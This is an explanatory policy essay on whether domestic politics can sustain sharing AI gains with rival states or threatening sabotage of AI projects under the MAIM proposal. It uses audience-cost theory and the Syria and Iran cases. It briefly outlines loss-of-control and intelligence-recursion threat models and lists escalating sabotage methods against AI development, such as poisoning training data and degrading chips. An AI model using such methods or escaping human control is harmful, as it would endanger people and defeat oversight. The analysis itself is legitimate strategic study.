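# Sharing AI gains with rival states or threatening sabotage: which can domestic politics sustain?

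## What is being compared, and whose consent it needs

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and many AI researchers expect the competition to lead to superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A government that believes its country is falling behind has reason to fear that the winner might acquire weapons nobody else can match, or might lose control of its system and endanger everyone. It can respond by racing harder and cutting back on safety testing, or by attacking the leader's data centres while an attack would still make a difference.

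Policy writers have proposed two ways to change a state's incentives in the race to build advanced AI. One is to promise the state that falls behind a share of what the leader gains, so that it loses less by coming second. The other is to threaten sabotage against any project that gets too far ahead, which makes winning less likely. (A third option is mutual restraint, in which both sides accept limits without payment or threat.) Both proposals depend on domestic politics, though their advocates tend to treat each state as a single person. A president would have to persuade legislators to pay a rival year after year, and a threat to disable a data centre works only if the rival believes that the politician making it could really give the order. The two states most directly involved are the United States and China, which announced a dialogue on advanced AI in September 2026.

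### Sharing AI gains

Sharing AI gains means giving another state money, access to AI systems, or development resources that come from advanced AI, usually in return for restraint. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sets out these three forms.

Development resources are the computing power, data, trained staff and knowledge of training methods used to build and run AI. A government could, for instance, pay for cloud-computing time for developers abroad. Access means the use of finished systems. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the Export-Import Bank, an American agency that finances purchases of American goods, authorised nearly $8 million so that foreign buyers could purchase American AI technology. That is a very small sum by the industry's standards. Financial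 proceeds are money. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of their profits above some very high threshold.

Sharing gains is meant to slow the AI race by making losing look less bad. Dennis and colleagues argue that if the promise to share is credible, a state may do better to cut its own AI investment and take its share than to gamble on a winner-takes-all contest. They also report that in formal models of AI competition, a gift of technology narrows the gap between leader and laggard. This improves the laggard's chance of winning, so a state that would have stayed out of the race may enter it. By that argument, cash is safer to share than chips or training methods.

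Most of the literature on sharing AI gains concerns poor countries. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, liken the practice to foreign aid, with the United States and China competing as donors for the loyalty of third countries. Much less has been written about payments from one of the two to the other. Dennis and colleagues say that a United States with a dominant lead might offer competitors restricted, conditional sharing to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests are safe, but they warn that this would be politically harder than sharing with anyone else. Sharing is hard even when the recipients are not military rivals. In 2023 only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, exceeded the United Nations target of spending 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid.

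*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen 2024) considers what the United States could offer a rival in exchange for giving up its most advanced AI work, and separates benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Benefit-sharing, such as monitored access to an American model one to three generations behind the best, leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged. Power-sharing changes that balance. Examples include giving the rival a veto over the development of new models or handing over model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system and let whoever holds them run it without anyone's permission. The line between the two is blurry, since a large stream of money that the giver can never cut off also starts to resemble power-sharing.

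Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to stop. Beijing would have to worry that the United States could go back on the agreement, keep sole control of the technology and leave China with nothing in return for stopping. If tensions were high, China might then prefer to attack American data centres before it was too late. Washington can cut off monitored access at any moment, which makes it easier to defend before Congress but worth less to Beijing. China could rely on model weights because nobody could take them back, and for the same reason an American legislator would hesitate to vote to transfer them.

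Private companies hold most of the gains from American AI, and Justen concedes that the more ambitious offers make sense only if the government comes to work very closely with those companies. Otherwise Washington would mostly have extra tax revenue to offer.

### Threatening sabotage

The best-known version of the sabotage threat is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a name that echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes MAIM as a situation in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

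Two dangers would trigger an attack. A rival might be close to a "strategic monopoly", a lead so large that it could dictate terms to everyone and perhaps escape nuclear retaliation. Or it might be running a serious risk of losing control of its AI. Other states don't need to know which is more likely, because their survival is at stake either way. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own and each generation designs the next.

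The means escalate in steps, starting with espionage against AI developers. The next step is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs poorly and nobody can be sure why. The later steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. The authors think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, and they want states to build up their capacity for cyberattack so that such strikes can be avoided.

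Rivals are supposed to hold back because they cannot protect what they are building. A large data centre above ground currently has no defence against hypersonic missiles. One built underground would take three to five times as long to construct and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and saboteurs could reach the site during construction. A government that understands this should expect to lose its investment before the project pays off.

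Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks on anyone, only describing a form of deterrence that already exists or soon will. But they also recommend steps to make the threat more effective, so the denial only partly holds. They hope the stand-off will give way to a slow, internationally supervised project with "negotiated benefit-sharing", which would combine the two schemes.

Critics have asked whether the threat would deter at all. Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and colleagues point out that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and see what happens. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that such a state would also have to spend heavily on hardening its facilities, which would slow it down, and would face further escalation if it ignored the early attacks.

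### Where domestic politics enters

A small calculation shows what each scheme changes. Take a state that is deciding whether to race. Let *q* be its chance of winning if nobody interferes, *G* the difference in value between winning and losing, and *c* the cost of racing. Let *p* be the chance that a rival sabotages the project before it succeeds, *s* the value of the share on offer to a state that stays out, and *r* the chance that the payments really arrive. If sabotage simply leaves the state as a loser, racing pays when

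*q* (1 − *p*) *G* > *c* + *r s*

Suppose, for illustration, that *G* is 100, *q* is 0.3 and *c* is 10. With no threat and no offer, racing is worth 30 and costs 10, so the state races. A share worth 25 that is certain to arrive raises the right-hand side to 35, and the state stays out. If the state believes the next American administration may well cancel the payments and puts *r* at 0.6, the right-hand side falls to 25 and it races. Likewise, with no share on offer, a 70 percent chance of sabotage cuts the value of racing to 9, just below its cost, so the state stays out, but a 50 percent chance leaves the value at 15 and the state races. Rehman's objection also applies here, because if racing costs very little, sabotage has to be almost certain before it deters.

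The calculation leaves out a lot, including the option of attacking first. But *r* and *p* depend largely on domestic politics in the country making the promise or threat. Foreign governments follow that country's news and elections, and will judge *r* and *p* for themselves.

Putnam's (1988) *Diplomacy and domestic politics* describes international negotiation as a two-level game, now a standard framework in political science. A government bargains with foreigners at one table and deals with its own legislators, parties, interest groups and voters at the other, and it cannot ignore either. A country's win-set is the set of all international agreements that its domestic actors would approve. A deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap.

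Suppose the United States offers China a fixed percentage of the tax it collects from AI companies if China stops training its largest models. The American president would pay up to 10 percent and the Chinese leader would accept as little as 4, so both prefer any figure in that range to a race. But Congress will not vote for more than 3 percent, and the Chinese military, which would lose the programme, will not accept less than 6. The American win-set runs from 0 to 3 percent and the Chinese one starts at 6, so the deal fails even though both leaders want it. The president might try to rescue it by adding inspections of Chinese data centres. If that brought Congress up to 7 percent, a deal at 6 or 7 would pass, unless the inspections offended the Chinese military enough to raise its minimum to 9.

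Putnam's main historical case is the successful Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to extra public spending and tax cuts worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan to new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and the United States to free its domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The three governments did nearly all of this. Putnam argues that in each country a powerful minority inside the government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and used the summit to get it past opponents at home. Historians have questioned how widely this model applies. Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, challenges it using archival research on the Vietnam talks. Still, Bonn suggests that a sharing deal would have much better prospects if an influential group in Washington wanted to share the gains for its own reasons, and one in Beijing wanted to slow down.

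A sabotage threat, by contrast, does not need another government's consent. Hendrycks and Khoja count this as an advantage and say that minimal forms of MAIM require no new treaty. But the more stable forms they prefer include verification and enforcement, which would again depend on the second government and its domestic opponents. They treat consent at home briefly, writing that once national security experts grasp the danger, norms will shift and states will not find it difficult to justify sabotage domestically. They support this with an analogy to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is a fair point about how far opinion can move, but it gives no reason to think that voters will change their minds in time.

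### Who has to agree

In the United States the president negotiates with foreign powers and commands the armed forces, so both schemes start there. Sharing soon requires other people's consent. Spending public money requires a law that passes both the House and the Senate. A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can always block it. A president can avoid that vote by making the commitment as an executive agreement, but a successor can often drop it as easily as the president made it. Courts matter because companies own the models, and a firm that the government ordered to hand over its weights would very likely sue. Voters choose the whole House every two years and a president every four.

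A threat needs far fewer people's consent to begin. The president can announce one alone, and can order a covert operation with notice to only a handful of legislators. Congress has more influence over a long campaign of open strikes, because it controls the money and claims a say over war. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, argues that an intelligence recursion could run its course in days or weeks, too quickly for any legislature to debate an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years under most projections.

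China holds no competitive national elections, and its legislature does not overrule the Communist Party leadership. But the leadership still has to keep the support, or at least the acquiescence, of the military and the security services, whose officers would have to accept a halt to China's own programme while the American one continued. A nationalist public cannot vote a leader out, but it can make a concession look like a humiliation, and a leader who has encouraged nationalism may find it hard to restrain. Putnam's warning against treating "the state" as having one opinion applies to China as well, although outsiders can see much less of the internal debate there than in Washington.

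### Three tests of political sustainability

Political sustainability is the chance that a policy is adopted, survives changes of government, and is carried out when it becomes burdensome. These are separate tests, because a policy can pass one and fail another.

Adoption means getting the approvals a government needs to begin. Sharing requires votes on money and perhaps a treaty. A sabotage threat may require only a speech and budgets for the cyber and military forces that would back it.

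Survival means whether a policy lasts when another party or leader takes over. A new president can stop asking Congress for the payments, or can let a predecessor's warning lapse by never repeating it. A new Chinese leader could likewise let a promise to hold back lapse, with less notice to the outside world.

Execution under cost means that the government does what it said it would do even when doing so hurts. A sharing agreement is tested in every recession and whenever the recipient enrages the donor's voters, while a sabotage threat may never be tested, because a threat that works does not have to be carried out. If the threat fails to deter, the leader must either launch an attack that invites retaliation or back down publicly and risk being punished by voters, which political scientists call an audience cost. So a threat with little support can look durable for years, and neither government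 may learn how weak it is until a rival starts the project it was meant to prevent.

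## How a public threat binds the leader who makes it

A president who warns a rival in private can drop the matter later with little political damage, because nobody at home knows what he said. If he gives the warning on television and then does nothing, his opponents will remind voters of it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, thought a leader could benefit from this risk, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws his steering wheel out of the window so that the other driver has to swerve. Fearon (1994) turned the idea into a mathematical model in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, and most later work on audience costs starts from that model.

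### Fearon's model

Two governments want the same thing, such as a piece of territory. At every moment, each leader can escalate, back down or attack. A leader who backs down loses the prize to the other side, while an attack by either leads to a war in which both suffer losses. Backing down also incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

*Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt, 2014) models a leader whose audience cost rises by *c* each week, so the audience cost of backing down in week *t* is *ct*. Let *w* be the cost of war. Before week *w*/*c*, *ct* is smaller than *w*, and the leader would rather back down than fight. After that week, he would rather attack.

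Suppose that each side would lose 12 points in a war, and that the audience cost, the penalty for backing down from a public threat, rises by 3 points a week for an elected president and by 1 for a dictator. After 4 weeks, backing down would hurt the president as much as war, so he is committed to fight. The dictator would reach that point only after 12 weeks. In week 4 he would lose 4 points by backing down and 12 by fighting, so he would back down. He can foresee this from the start, and his penalty grows each week he waits, so he gives way on the first day. The president wins without losing any points because voters would have punished him more for backing down.

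In that example each leader knows everything about the other, whereas Fearon assumes that leaders know how much a war would hurt them but can only guess how much it would hurt their opponent. Leaders who could not bear a war tend to back down early, while doing so still causes them little political damage, so one who keeps escalating in public is more likely to mean it. The growing audience cost can also give a leader a reason to fight that he did not have when the crisis began.

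The danger is that both leaders may pass the point of no return before either learns how determined the other is, and so go to war over something neither would have fought for at the outset. Fearon concludes that the side with the stronger domestic audience, typically a democracy, is always less likely to back down. The known military balance has no direct effect once the crisis is under way, because both leaders took it into account before the crisis began.

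Özyurt changes one assumption by supposing that some leaders will never retreat whatever the stakes, perhaps because they are sure that politicians at home would reject any concession. An ordinary leader can then bluff by imitating a stubborn one. In equilibrium, each side gives way at random, at a rate that leaves its opponent indifferent between waiting and quitting. If the prize is worth *v*, that rate is *c*/(*v* + *ct*), using the opponent's *c*. With a prize of 10, the dictator in the example starts by giving way at a rate of 30 percent a week and the president at 10 percent. A dictator who is still holding out after a month is therefore more convincing than a president who has held out as long. Exposure to voters can be a handicap if stubborn leaders are common enough, or if the prize is small compared with the cost of war.

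Leaders seem to choose when to make their threats explicit. Özyurt notes that George H. W. Bush explicitly threatened Saddam Hussein over Kuwait in 1990, but that he and Bill Clinton both stayed vague about Bosnia.

### A threat to sabotage, in numbers

The same reasoning applies to a leader who has threatened to disable a rival's AI project. Let *B* be the loss from letting the project proceed, *S* the expected cost of sabotage, including whatever the rival does in return, and *a* the audience cost of threatening and then doing nothing. The leader attacks if

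*S* < *B* + *a*

If *B* = 10, *S* = 15 and *a* = 6, a leader who has made no public threat will not attack, because the leader would lose 15 by attacking and only 10 from the rival's project. The rival can work this out. After a public threat, the leader would lose 16 (10 + 6) by doing nothing, so the leader attacks.

The leader ends up losing 15, when he would have lost only 10 by staying silent. With these numbers, the threat was worth making only if it had a better than one in three chance of stopping the rival. That chance depends partly on politics in the other country. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, observe in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that if an American president negotiated under a Chinese threat, opponents could portray the president as weak and giving in to blackmail. The target's leader also faces a domestic audience, so a president who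 has publicly sworn not to yield may keep building even after the threatening government can no longer back down.

Now suppose that 2 of the 6 points are belligerence cost, the penalty for making the threat. The leader lost those 2 points when he made the speech, and attacking will not win them back. Only the other 4, the inconsistency cost, depend on what he does next. He would lose 14 points by retreating and 15 by attacking, so he retreats. Someone who had measured only the total of 6 would have predicted an attack.

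A penalty too small to force an attack may still help a leader bargain. This leader loses 14 if he walks away with nothing, so he will press harder than before for inspections or a partial halt, and a rival who understands his position may offer them.

### What survey experiments have found

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence that voters impose such a penalty. Tomz told American adults about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version, the president says the United States will stay out, and it does. In another, the president threatens to push the invaders out but sends no troops. The invader takes over the neighbour in both versions, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher when he had made the threat. Tomz found the penalty under a wide range of conditions. When he asked people for their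 reasons, they mentioned inconsistency, lost credibility and general incompetence.

The penalty also grew with escalation. Displays of force before a conflict added little to it, but backing down after fighting had begun drew a larger penalty than dropping a verbal threat. MAIM recommends starting with small attacks and working upwards, so a government that admitted to the early attacks would find it harder to stop there.

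*The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, an experimental study by Trager and Lynn Vavreck, found that presidents can control the size of the audience cost and make it very large. If so, a president who wanted to bind himself to a threat over AI probably could, though he might not want to.

Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, found that Republicans punished Donald Trump for an empty threat about as much as Democrats and independents did, even though his supporters forgive him a great deal. But the study took place during the transition after the 2016 election, before he had taken office, and a decade of his threats and reversals may since have changed what voters expect.

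*Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger 2016) sets out to correct a flaw in Tomz's comparison. The president who threatens force and then retreats differs from the one who stays out both because he broke his word and because he made a threat. Separating the inconsistency cost from the belligerence cost requires a third president, who makes the threat and carries it out. Among voters, hawks mind the broken word, while doves are just as bothered by the belligerence.

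So the same total penalty can bind one leader but not another. If a president with hawkish supporters faces an audience cost of 6, of which 5.5 is inconsistency cost, he would lose 15.5 by retreating in the example above, so he attacks. A president with dovish supporters might also face a total of 6, but with only 2 for inconsistency. He retreats easily, because he incurred most of the penalty when he made the threat.

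A president with a good excuse for backing down also loses less public support. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz ran an experiment in which the president could cite new information that made backing down prudent. They wrote in an early version of that work that audience costs "shrink dramatically" when the president can shape how the public sees the crisis. Few voters can check a claim about what a foreign AI model can do, so a president who wanted such an excuse could easily find one.

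Respondents may care less about consistency than these studies imply. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on a political science blog, summarises an experiment on perceived competence. Many people who read that a leader backed down infer that he misjudged his opponent. Perceived incompetence accounted for a 28 percent drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. If that is right, a leader can escape most of the penalty by making his retreat look competent.

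### Doubts from the historical record

Respondents in an experiment notice an empty threat because they are given a short paragraph describing it, but real voters may miss one among everything else they read. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, therefore searched crises after 1945 for leaders who suffered politically for failing to carry out a threat, and found hardly any.

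This is partly because leaders seldom make threats clear enough to break. Eisenhower's government promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing", which left it free to do almost anything. Leaders who want to back out can say that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned against, or that a concession on another issue made action unnecessary. They can also claim that a small gesture, such as boycotting an Olympics, fulfilled the threat.

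Snyder and Borghard also think that voters care mainly about the policy. They found no case in which a public that had opposed using force punished a leader for failing to use it. When a leader did suffer, the public was usually already hawkish and had often demanded the threat, so it is hard to tell whether it was punishing the bluff or just a policy it disliked. National honour makes this harder still to tell, because a leader who lets a rival encroach on the country's interests may look weak even if he never promised to resist.

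The Fashoda crisis of 1898, in which Britain and France both claimed a stretch of the upper Nile, shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a public threat. The British government published its uncompromising diplomatic letters, which seemed to leave it no room to retreat. But it would probably have stood firm even if it had kept them private, because the public was already furious and hard-liners in the cabinet were already pushing a prime minister who would have preferred to be flexible.

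The threatened government may also fail to notice that the leader fears his own voters, or may doubt that this fear will decide what he does. Psychologists find that people tend to see opponents as more united than they are and to attribute their behaviour to character. If Snyder and Borghard are right that authoritarian governments see democracies this way, Beijing might give little weight to an American president's domestic troubles.

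Defenders of the theory usually reply that audience costs are hard to see because they work. A leader who expects a heavy penalty avoids threats he might have to abandon, so the record contains few punishments. Kenneth Schultz has called audience costs the "dark matter" of political science for this reason. But this argument could explain away almost any absence of evidence. Snyder and Borghard also answer that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that researchers can then examine what happens to them.

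Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, tried to get around the problem by estimating audience costs indirectly. They fitted a model of repeated disputes between countries to the historical record. In the model, a leader may accept a large penalty today if he expects the resulting peace to last. They find that higher audience costs lead to more peace overall. The estimates depend on the model, but they suggest that leaders can face pressure to keep their word even if few are punished for breaking it.

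Marc Trachtenberg, a historian, raised similar doubts in 2012 after studying great-power crises that ended without war. He argued that democratic leaders rarely tied their own hands in these crises, that opponents paid little attention when they did, and that other factors explained the outcomes better. Slantchev, who works on formal models of conflict, replied that part of this criticism does not apply, because audience-cost theory does not say which kinds of government can generate the costs. Leaders may also take such care to keep their threats vague because they fear what would happen if they broke a clear one.

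Voters might have good reason to punish a retreat even if they don't care about consistency. *Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost* examines what rule citizens should adopt to keep their leaders in line. The best rule always punishes a leader who starts a crisis and then backs down, because this discourages leaders from starting crises they cannot finish. Whether citizens should punish retreat more than war depends on how damaging a war would be and what they would have to accept without one.

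### Obama's red line in Syria

In August 2012 Barack Obama told reporters that the movement or use of chemical weapons in Syria would be a red line for the United States and would change his calculations, but he did not say what he would do if it was crossed. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, by the American government's estimate. The administration blamed Bashar al-Assad's forces and prepared air strikes.

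Obama's position then weakened quickly. The British House of Commons voted against taking part in strikes, and polls showed that more Americans opposed them than supported them. On 31 August he announced that he had decided to act but would first ask Congress, where approval looked doubtful. Before either chamber had voted, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Obama accepted, and the strikes did not happen.

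In the terms of the earlier example, *S* turned out to be higher than he had thought, and *B* was modest because the attack had not harmed the United States directly. He would therefore have carried out the threat only if *a* was large, and he found ways to reduce it. Asking Congress spread the responsibility for a retreat. The Russian plan let him argue that the threat had succeeded, a nearly pure example of the excuse about concessions.

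Hawkish politicians and commentators attacked Obama for years afterwards, but most of the public approved of trying diplomacy first, and there is little evidence that ordinary voters punished him. That fits Snyder and Borghard's finding about dovish publics. Obama was also in his second term and could not run again, so voters had less leverage over him.

Even so, the warning had some effect. Syria declared a large stock of chemical weapons and handed it over for destruction, though it evidently kept or rebuilt some, because its forces used sarin again in 2017. Assad and his Russian backers seem to have thought strikes likely enough that they made concessions to avoid them, even though Obama was visibly struggling to win support at home.

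A president who had threatened China's AI programme would face a harder version of the same choice. China could retaliate far more severely than Syria, and a promise to stop training a model is much harder to check than the destruction of a stockpile that inspectors can count.

### Leaders who do not face elections

Fearon expected democracies to be better at generating audience costs, which would make an American threat more believable than a Chinese one. Jessica Weeks, a political scientist, disputed this in 2008, arguing that elites can impose these costs as well as voters. A dictator can face them if the elites around him have reason to punish him and can act together, and if foreign governments can see that they might. In her statistical analysis of military disputes, democracies were no better at generating audience costs than most autocracies.

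China meets these conditions only in part. The Communist Party's senior figures and the military could in principle turn on a leader who had embarrassed the country. But the more power one man holds, the harder it is for those around him to organise against him, and foreigners know very little about what they think. A Chinese leader might be unable to back down from a threat and still fail to convince Washington that he can't.

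The public can also put some pressure on him. In 2019, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe reported two survey experiments in China. One used a hypothetical crisis, and the other reminded people of recent events in China's territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, much as Americans did. But they approved of vague tough talk even when the government didn't act on it. They also accepted restraint more readily when the government said that China would prevail later.

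This gives Beijing a reason to prefer bluster, which pleases the audience at home and leaves the government free to do nothing. But foreign governments learn to discount it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, and worries that the United States might wrongly dismiss a real threat against its AI projects as another of these. He suggests gradual escalation, in which Beijing proves it is serious by doing something small before it threatens anything large.

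### When nobody can say whether the line was crossed

Obama's threat was fairly clear about what would trigger a response, though vague about what the response would be. With AI, the trigger is unclear too, and this has been the main complaint about MAIM from the beginning.

David Abecassis lists the conditions for successful deterrence in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that represents only his own views. The government making the threat must be able to explain beforehand where the line is and detect when a rival crosses it. The rival must be unable to reach the forbidden result without crossing that line. The government must also have the means and the will to act, and the threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain. Finally, the rival must respond to incentives.

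The best candidate for a red line under MAIM is fully automated AI research, or the "intelligence recursion." Abecassis writes in a MIRI essay that this is about as late as anyone could react. AI already helps human researchers, and its share of the work will grow smoothly, so a government could approach full automation in steps too small for any one to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. Developers can also make a finished model considerably more capable by adding tools or training it further, sometimes to their own surprise, so a model that looked harmless when a foreign government assessed it might not stay harmless.

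Wildeford and Delaney contrast this with nuclear war, where missiles in flight leave little doubt about what has happened. Jason Ross Arnold examines the problems of watching a rival in more detail in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much and are hard to see from outside. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a strong model built with far less computing power than its American rivals used. Progress may also come in bursts and in many laboratories at once. In addition, spying only to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal from it.

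A state can overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing ahead, when China is preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service. An attack would then start a needless conflict. A state could also miss a new method until its rival has won.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AI systems designing their successors is a specific enough line, and that inspections could support an earlier one if it proves too late. They concede that "artificial general intelligence" would be too vacuous a threshold, but they deny that deterrence needs great precision. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Governments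 can clarify a vague line by talking or, in the worst case, by launching a small early attack to show the rival that it has gone too far.

Delaney gives a similar example. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would surely be bolder if it knew nothing would happen.

These are good replies to the claim that vague threats never deter, but they don't address how vagueness affects the leader's position at home. To the extent that threats protect the American grid, they do so because losing it would be so terrible that a president would want to respond whatever he had said. In the earlier notation, *B* is larger than *S*, so the audience cost is unnecessary. Hendrycks and Khoja think the same would be true of superintelligence, since a rival that built it first could threaten everyone's survival. If national leaders came to share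 that view, they would want to carry out their threats even if voters wouldn't punish them for backing down.

Vagueness reduces audience costs in doubtful cases, which are the cases where they matter. In the earlier example, *B* = 10, *S* = 15 and *a* = 6. If all 6 are inconsistency cost, the threat binds as long as everyone agrees that the rival has crossed the line, because doing nothing then brings a total loss of 16, against 15 for an attack. If the intelligence agencies are only 80 percent sure that the project is what it appears to be, the expected loss from leaving it alone falls to 8. If the doubt also persuades enough voters to halve the audience cost to 3, the total loss from doing nothing is 11, and the leader can retreat while insisting that the line still stands. The rival can make the same calculation, which gives it a strong reason to keep the evidence ambiguous.

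Hendrycks and Khoja suggest small covert attacks as a way of communicating. Such attacks may show a rival which actions the attacker won't tolerate, but they do not bind the attacker at home if voters never learn of them.

Inspections would make it easier to tell when a rival has crossed the line, but Abecassis's MIRI essay points out a circular problem. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, yet without inspections nobody can tell when the threat should apply. Threatening targets unrelated to AI might solve this, but with a much higher risk of war.

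After weighing arguments on both sides, Delaney estimates that MAIM's predictions have about a 25 percent chance of coming true. He multiplies a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then use sabotage to delay the American programme by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that the full sequence can be unlikely even when each step is more likely than not.

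Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Foreign governments can watch those activities more easily, and a president could less plausibly claim that nothing had happened. But an earlier line makes the danger look more remote to voters, and the president would have to persuade them to risk war with China over something like an unfinished data centre.

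## Carrying out sabotage: public support, secrecy and retaliation

Voters will sometimes support attacking a country to stop it from building a weapon. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) asked American and British adults to consider a country that was developing nuclear weapons, would have its first bomb within six months, and had refused all requests to stop. In the scenario, an attack on the country's nuclear sites would prevent it from building any. They randomly varied some of the country's features, including whether it was a democracy.

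Just over half of the Americans and about a third of the Britons supported striking an autocracy. Support for striking an otherwise identical democracy was 11 percentage points lower in the United States and 13 points lower in Britain. People saw a democracy's bomb as less of a threat and had stronger moral objections to attacking it. They did not expect the attack to cost more or be more likely to fail.

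Rathbun, Sebastian and Pomeroy argue in *Separate but Unequal* that much of the reluctance instead arises because the word "democracy" makes respondents picture a mostly white country. Under either explanation, an American president would start with more support for threatening a Chinese project than a French one.

Half the public is not a lot, given how favourable the scenario was. The attack was sure to work, and everyone knows what a nuclear bomb does. A president who wanted to bomb a data centre would have to explain what its computers were doing and why that was dangerous, and could probably promise only a delay.

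### The strikes on Iran

On 22 June 2025 the United States carried out roughly the attack that Tomz and Weeks had asked about. American bombers and a submarine struck three Iranian nuclear sites, joining a war that Israel had begun nine days earlier. In a CNN poll immediately afterwards, 56 percent of Americans disapproved of the strikes and 44 percent approved, with the parties sharply divided. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, with enough warning that nobody died, and Donald Trump announced a ceasefire the same day. On 27 June the Senate voted 53 to 47 against a resolution that would have required Congress's approval for further attacks.

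A US president was able to bomb Iran's nuclear programme without majority support because the operation ended before his opponents could do much about it. It was less clear how much the bombing achieved, since an early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the delay to the programme at a few months and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years.

The next campaign was much longer. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hitting its navy and missile forces. The war's aims went far beyond stopping a weapons programme, so it is only a rough guide to how Americans would react to attacks on data centres. According to The Jerusalem Post's *One in three American back US, Iran war*, approval of the war was below 40 percent from the first strikes onwards, unlike in the opening months of other recent conflicts.

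Republicans in Congress supported the president at first. Six days into the war, the House voted 219 to 212 against a resolution to block further action, according to KIOS's *House rejects measure to constrain Trump's authorities in Iran* (2026). The Senate had just stopped a similar resolution, and Rand Paul of Kentucky was the only Republican who voted for it.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days to end hostilities that Congress has not authorised. As that deadline approached in the Iran war, the Trump administration argued that a ceasefire on 7 April had stopped the 60-day count. Trump told Congress on 1 May that hostilities had "terminated", but he restarted military action on 7 July. By late July the war had killed 18 American service members, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*.

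By then Congress had already told him to stop. On 23 June the Senate voted by a margin of two to adopt a resolution that the House had passed (CBS News, *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump*, 2026). It was the first time both chambers had directed a president to withdraw forces from hostilities under the 1973 law (Zengerle, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, 2026).

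Trump ignored the resolution, which was a concurrent resolution and so did not go to him for signature. The 1973 law requires the president to obey such resolutions, but administrations of both parties have called that provision unconstitutional, as CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* explains. A resolution that does go to the president has firmer legal force, but he can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

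Few Republican senators voted to end the war, and some who did later reversed their position. Bill Cassidy of Louisiana voted to end it in June, about a month after losing a primary in which Trump had endorsed an opponent. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, did so in September. On 19 November both voted against another resolution, which failed by 51 votes to 48, according to Murray in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*.

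That vote came just over two weeks after midterm elections in which the Republicans lost both chambers. *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war* (Lange, 2026) reports a poll in which 71 percent of Americans, and 51 percent of Republicans, wanted Congress to pass legislation ending the conflict. The war contributed to the defeat, but so did anger about prices, and the two are hard to separate because the war had made fuel more expensive.

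Congress has more power over the war's funding. The Pentagon put the cost at $48.3 billion by mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations* (2026). Tillis and Josh Hawley of Missouri, who both opposed the November resolution, indicated that they might restrict funding instead. But Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, warned that a president can move money within the Pentagon and that opponents might eventually have to go to court.

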